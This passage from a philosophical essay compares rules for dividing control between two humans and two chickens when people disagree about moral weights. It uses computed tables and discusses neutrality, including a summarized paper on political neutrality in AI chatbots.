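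Once the draw is over, the loser has the same complaint as any other dissenter, so a lottery is most appealing when the thing at stake can't be divided. Control can be divided, and splitting the difference can be better for everyone than a coin toss because it gives each member the same expected control without the risk. Suppose again that each member's welfare rises with the square root of its share. A chicken with an even chance of 4.5% or 25% has an expected welfare of 0.36, compared with 0.38 from a certain 14.8%. A human with an even chance of 45.5% or 25% has an expected welfare of 0.587, compared with 0.594 from a certain 35.2%.

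Many small lotteries would come close to the average anyway. If the agent divided the world into 100 equal regions and tossed a separate coin for each, each chicken's total control would usually fall within about two percentage points of 14.8%. The results would then be nearly as even as the chances, whereas a single toss for the whole world makes only the chances even.

### What changes when the rule changes

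Most of the rules for combining Alice's and Bob's views have some claim to treat people equally. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters, using each member's share of control before anyone makes gifts. The last two columns show how much of all control each human thinks is in the wrong hands. These figures are calculated from the example, not taken from a published source.

| Rule | Each human | Each chicken | In the wrong hands, according to Alice | In the wrong hands, according to Bob |
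|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's weights | 45.5% | 4.5% | 0% | 40.9% |
| Geometric mean of Alice's and Bob's | 38.0% | 12.0% | 14.9% | 26.0% |
| Arithmetic mean of Alice's and Bob's | 35.2% | 14.8% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Mutual weighting by the humans | 32.3% | 17.7% | 26.4% | 14.5% |
| Bob's weights | 25% | 25% | 40.9% | 0% |
| Average over all four members | 17.6% | 32.4% | 55.7% | 14.8% |
| Mutual weighting by all four | 0% | 50% | 90.9% | 50% |

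When only the humans vote, changing the formula moves a chicken's share by at most 5.7 percentage points, from 12.0% to 17.7%. Letting the chickens vote has a much larger effect, raising each chicken's share by 17.6 points under the arithmetic mean and by 32.3 points under mutual weighting. The geometric mean fails when chickens vote, because each chicken gives nothing to anyone else. Every member therefore gets a zero from at least one chicken, which makes every member's geometric mean zero.

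How much the rule matters depends on who votes. Replacing the arithmetic mean with mutual weighting adds 3 points to a chicken's share when the humans vote alone, but 17.6 points when all four vote, because the humans keep passing weight to chickens that pass none back. Under mutual weighting with all four voting, each human would be further from the division they want than if they had accepted the other human's weights.

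The size of the disagreement matters too. The next table keeps Bob's view the same and changes how many chickens Alice thinks one human is worth. It shows how much control each chicken would have.

| Alice counts one human as | Geometric mean, humans only | Arithmetic mean, humans only | Mutual weighting, humans only | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 chickens | 20.7% | 20.8% | 21.4% | 35.4% |
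| 10 chickens | 12.0% | 14.8% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| 1,000 chickens | 1.5% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 31.3% |

When Alice and Bob nearly agree, the three formulas give almost the same answer, so the choice between them matters little. But the formulas differ by 15 points when Alice gives chickens almost no weight, nearly as much as the 19-point change from adding the chickens' votes to the arithmetic mean.

These comparisons also assume that a chicken with a vote gives all its weight to itself. A trustee voting for the chicken might instead propose equal shares for all four members, as Bob does. If both chickens' trustees did this and all four members had votes, each chicken would get 19.9% under the arithmetic mean and 18.6% under mutual weighting, instead of 32.4% and 50%. In that case, only about 5 of the 17.6 points that each chicken gained under the arithmetic mean would come from having votes,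 and the rest from the assumption that the chickens vote only for themselves.

### Degrees of bias

Whether the arithmetic mean is neutral between Alice and Bob depends on how we measure its distance from their views. Measured in shares of control, it is equally far from what each of them wants. But we could instead measure by what factor a chicken's weight relative to a human's differs from what each thinks right. The arithmetic mean gives a chicken 4.2 times the relative weight that Alice would, while Bob would give it only 2.4 times as much as the mean does. On this measure the geometric mean is halfway, because it differs from each view by a factor of about 3.2. Alice could therefore defend the geometric mean as the true midpoint and Bob the arithmetic mean, each choosing the measure that suited them.

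With more people, there may be no point equally far from what each of them wants. Iwasa imagines a state that provides some amount of a good. One citizen wants −4 units and another wants 6, so 1 unit is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, providing 1 suits that citizen perfectly but not the other two, and no amount is equally far from all three. The argument is weaker if the state can adjust more than one thing, since three people whose preferences form a triangle do have a point equally far from all of them. But a large population will rarely have such a point.

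Iwasa adds that the state could approximate neutrality by providing 1,000 units, which is almost equally far from what each of the three wants, though none of them would be happy with that. An agent that destroyed everything would also leave no one better served than anyone else. Equal distance is worth having only if the result is reasonably close to what people want, so a useful measure of bias has to include both the gap between the last two columns of the first table and the size of the numbers in them. By that standard, all three compromises between the humans are much less biased than mutual weighting by all four, or than either human taking all control, which would leave 54.5% of it in the wrong hands according to Alice and 75% according to Bob. It is much harder to justify choosing one of the three compromises over the others.

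Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view about chatbots that answer political questions. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, they argue that moderate answers are political positions too, that silence favours whichever side is stronger, and that a model could be neutral on average but biased in a particular answer. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, including refusing to answer, presenting every reasonable view, labelling biased answers, responding the same way to every user, and having a variety of AI systems in use. They accept that each has drawbacks. Presenting every reasonable view, for example, requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. They also rate refusal as fair, which is hard to reconcile with their point about silence. They rely on Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", whereas Iwasa reads Raz as denying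 that a state can even approximate it. Both readings could be right, since neutrality might come in degrees that people cannot measure without first agreeing on a baseline.

### What would settle these disputes

*Neutrality, Political* suggests that the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact must reflect the deeper values behind the principle. For Patten, the value is fairness, and he says that his view depends on a resourcist conception of justice, on which people are owed fair shares of resources and not equal success. He defends this by arguing that people with a fair share are responsible for their own tastes. If so, evidence about which beings can change what they want would help settle who is owed equal treatment and who is owed something closer to equal results. The argument from responsibility does not show that an equal share is enough for a hen, because she cannot decide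 to need less space the way a cricket lover can decide to take up softball.

To settle the baseline, Alice and Bob would need a theory of what each being was owed before anyone took control. They could also agree in advance to measure every proposal against the same starting point, which would give them the shared expectations that Sadurski relies on. This agreement would settle the baseline between the two of them, but the chickens could not take part.

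The choice of formula depends partly on what Alice and Bob disagree about. If they differ only over how much chickens can feel, there is a case for holding the value of a human constant, which gives each chicken 17.7%. If they are competing claimants with an equal right to decide who controls what, averaging their proposals is more natural and gives 14.8%. Someone who thinks that neither shares nor human welfare should set the unit has a reason to choose the geometric mean, which gives 12.0%. Alice and Bob could make progress by asking each other whether any discovery about chickens would change their minds.

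Whether a chicken should vote for itself depends on what a vote is meant to express. If votes express interests, a vote for itself is a reasonable guess at what a chicken would choose. If they express judgements about how much others should count, the chicken has none, so it should abstain or have a trustee judge on its behalf.
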